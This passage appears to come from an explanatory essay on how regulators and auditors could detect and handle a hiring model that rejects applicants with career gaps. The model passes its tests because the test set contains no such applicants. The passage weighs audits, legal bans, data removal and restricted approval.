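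Requiring developers to justify the training target would probably not help, because the target may be sensible, such as performance after a year, and the developer would defend it honestly. Requiring them to compare alternative systems is more promising. Systems A and B give the same result for every applicant in the test but different results for many applicants with career gaps. If the developer ran both on an employer's past applications, the results would differ only for applicants with career gaps, and someone would probably notice.

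An auditor with access to the training records might see that very few past employees had a long gap between jobs. Internal tools might show that the model responds strongly to employment dates. Either finding would be a good reason to run the matched test.

A law could forbid hiring systems to reject people because of career gaps. System B would be illegal before it rejected anyone, although an inspector would still have to find the rule in the system. If the law copied the emissions rule, an employer could justify rejecting people for career gaps when a job required recent practice, but only if no other method, such as a skills test, would do. Removing employment dates from the data would be easier to check but less reliable, because a model can estimate a gap from graduation year and total experience.

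Finally, the regulator could approve System B only for applicants like those in its test and require people to assess the rest. If equal numbers of men and women applied, staff would have to assess 30% of the women's applications and 2% of the men's, or 16% overall. This would prevent the automatic rejections but could make women wait longer for a decision, and the staff might be prejudiced against career gaps too.

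For this system, a sensible first step would be to compare the tested applicants with the employer's real ones. A computer can compare every recorded feature, so nobody needs to suspect career gaps in advance. Long gaps would stand out because none of the tested applicants had them, compared with 16% of applicants in use. The auditor could then run the matched CVs, and the employer could keep applicants with gaps out of the automated process until the developer had fixed the fault.
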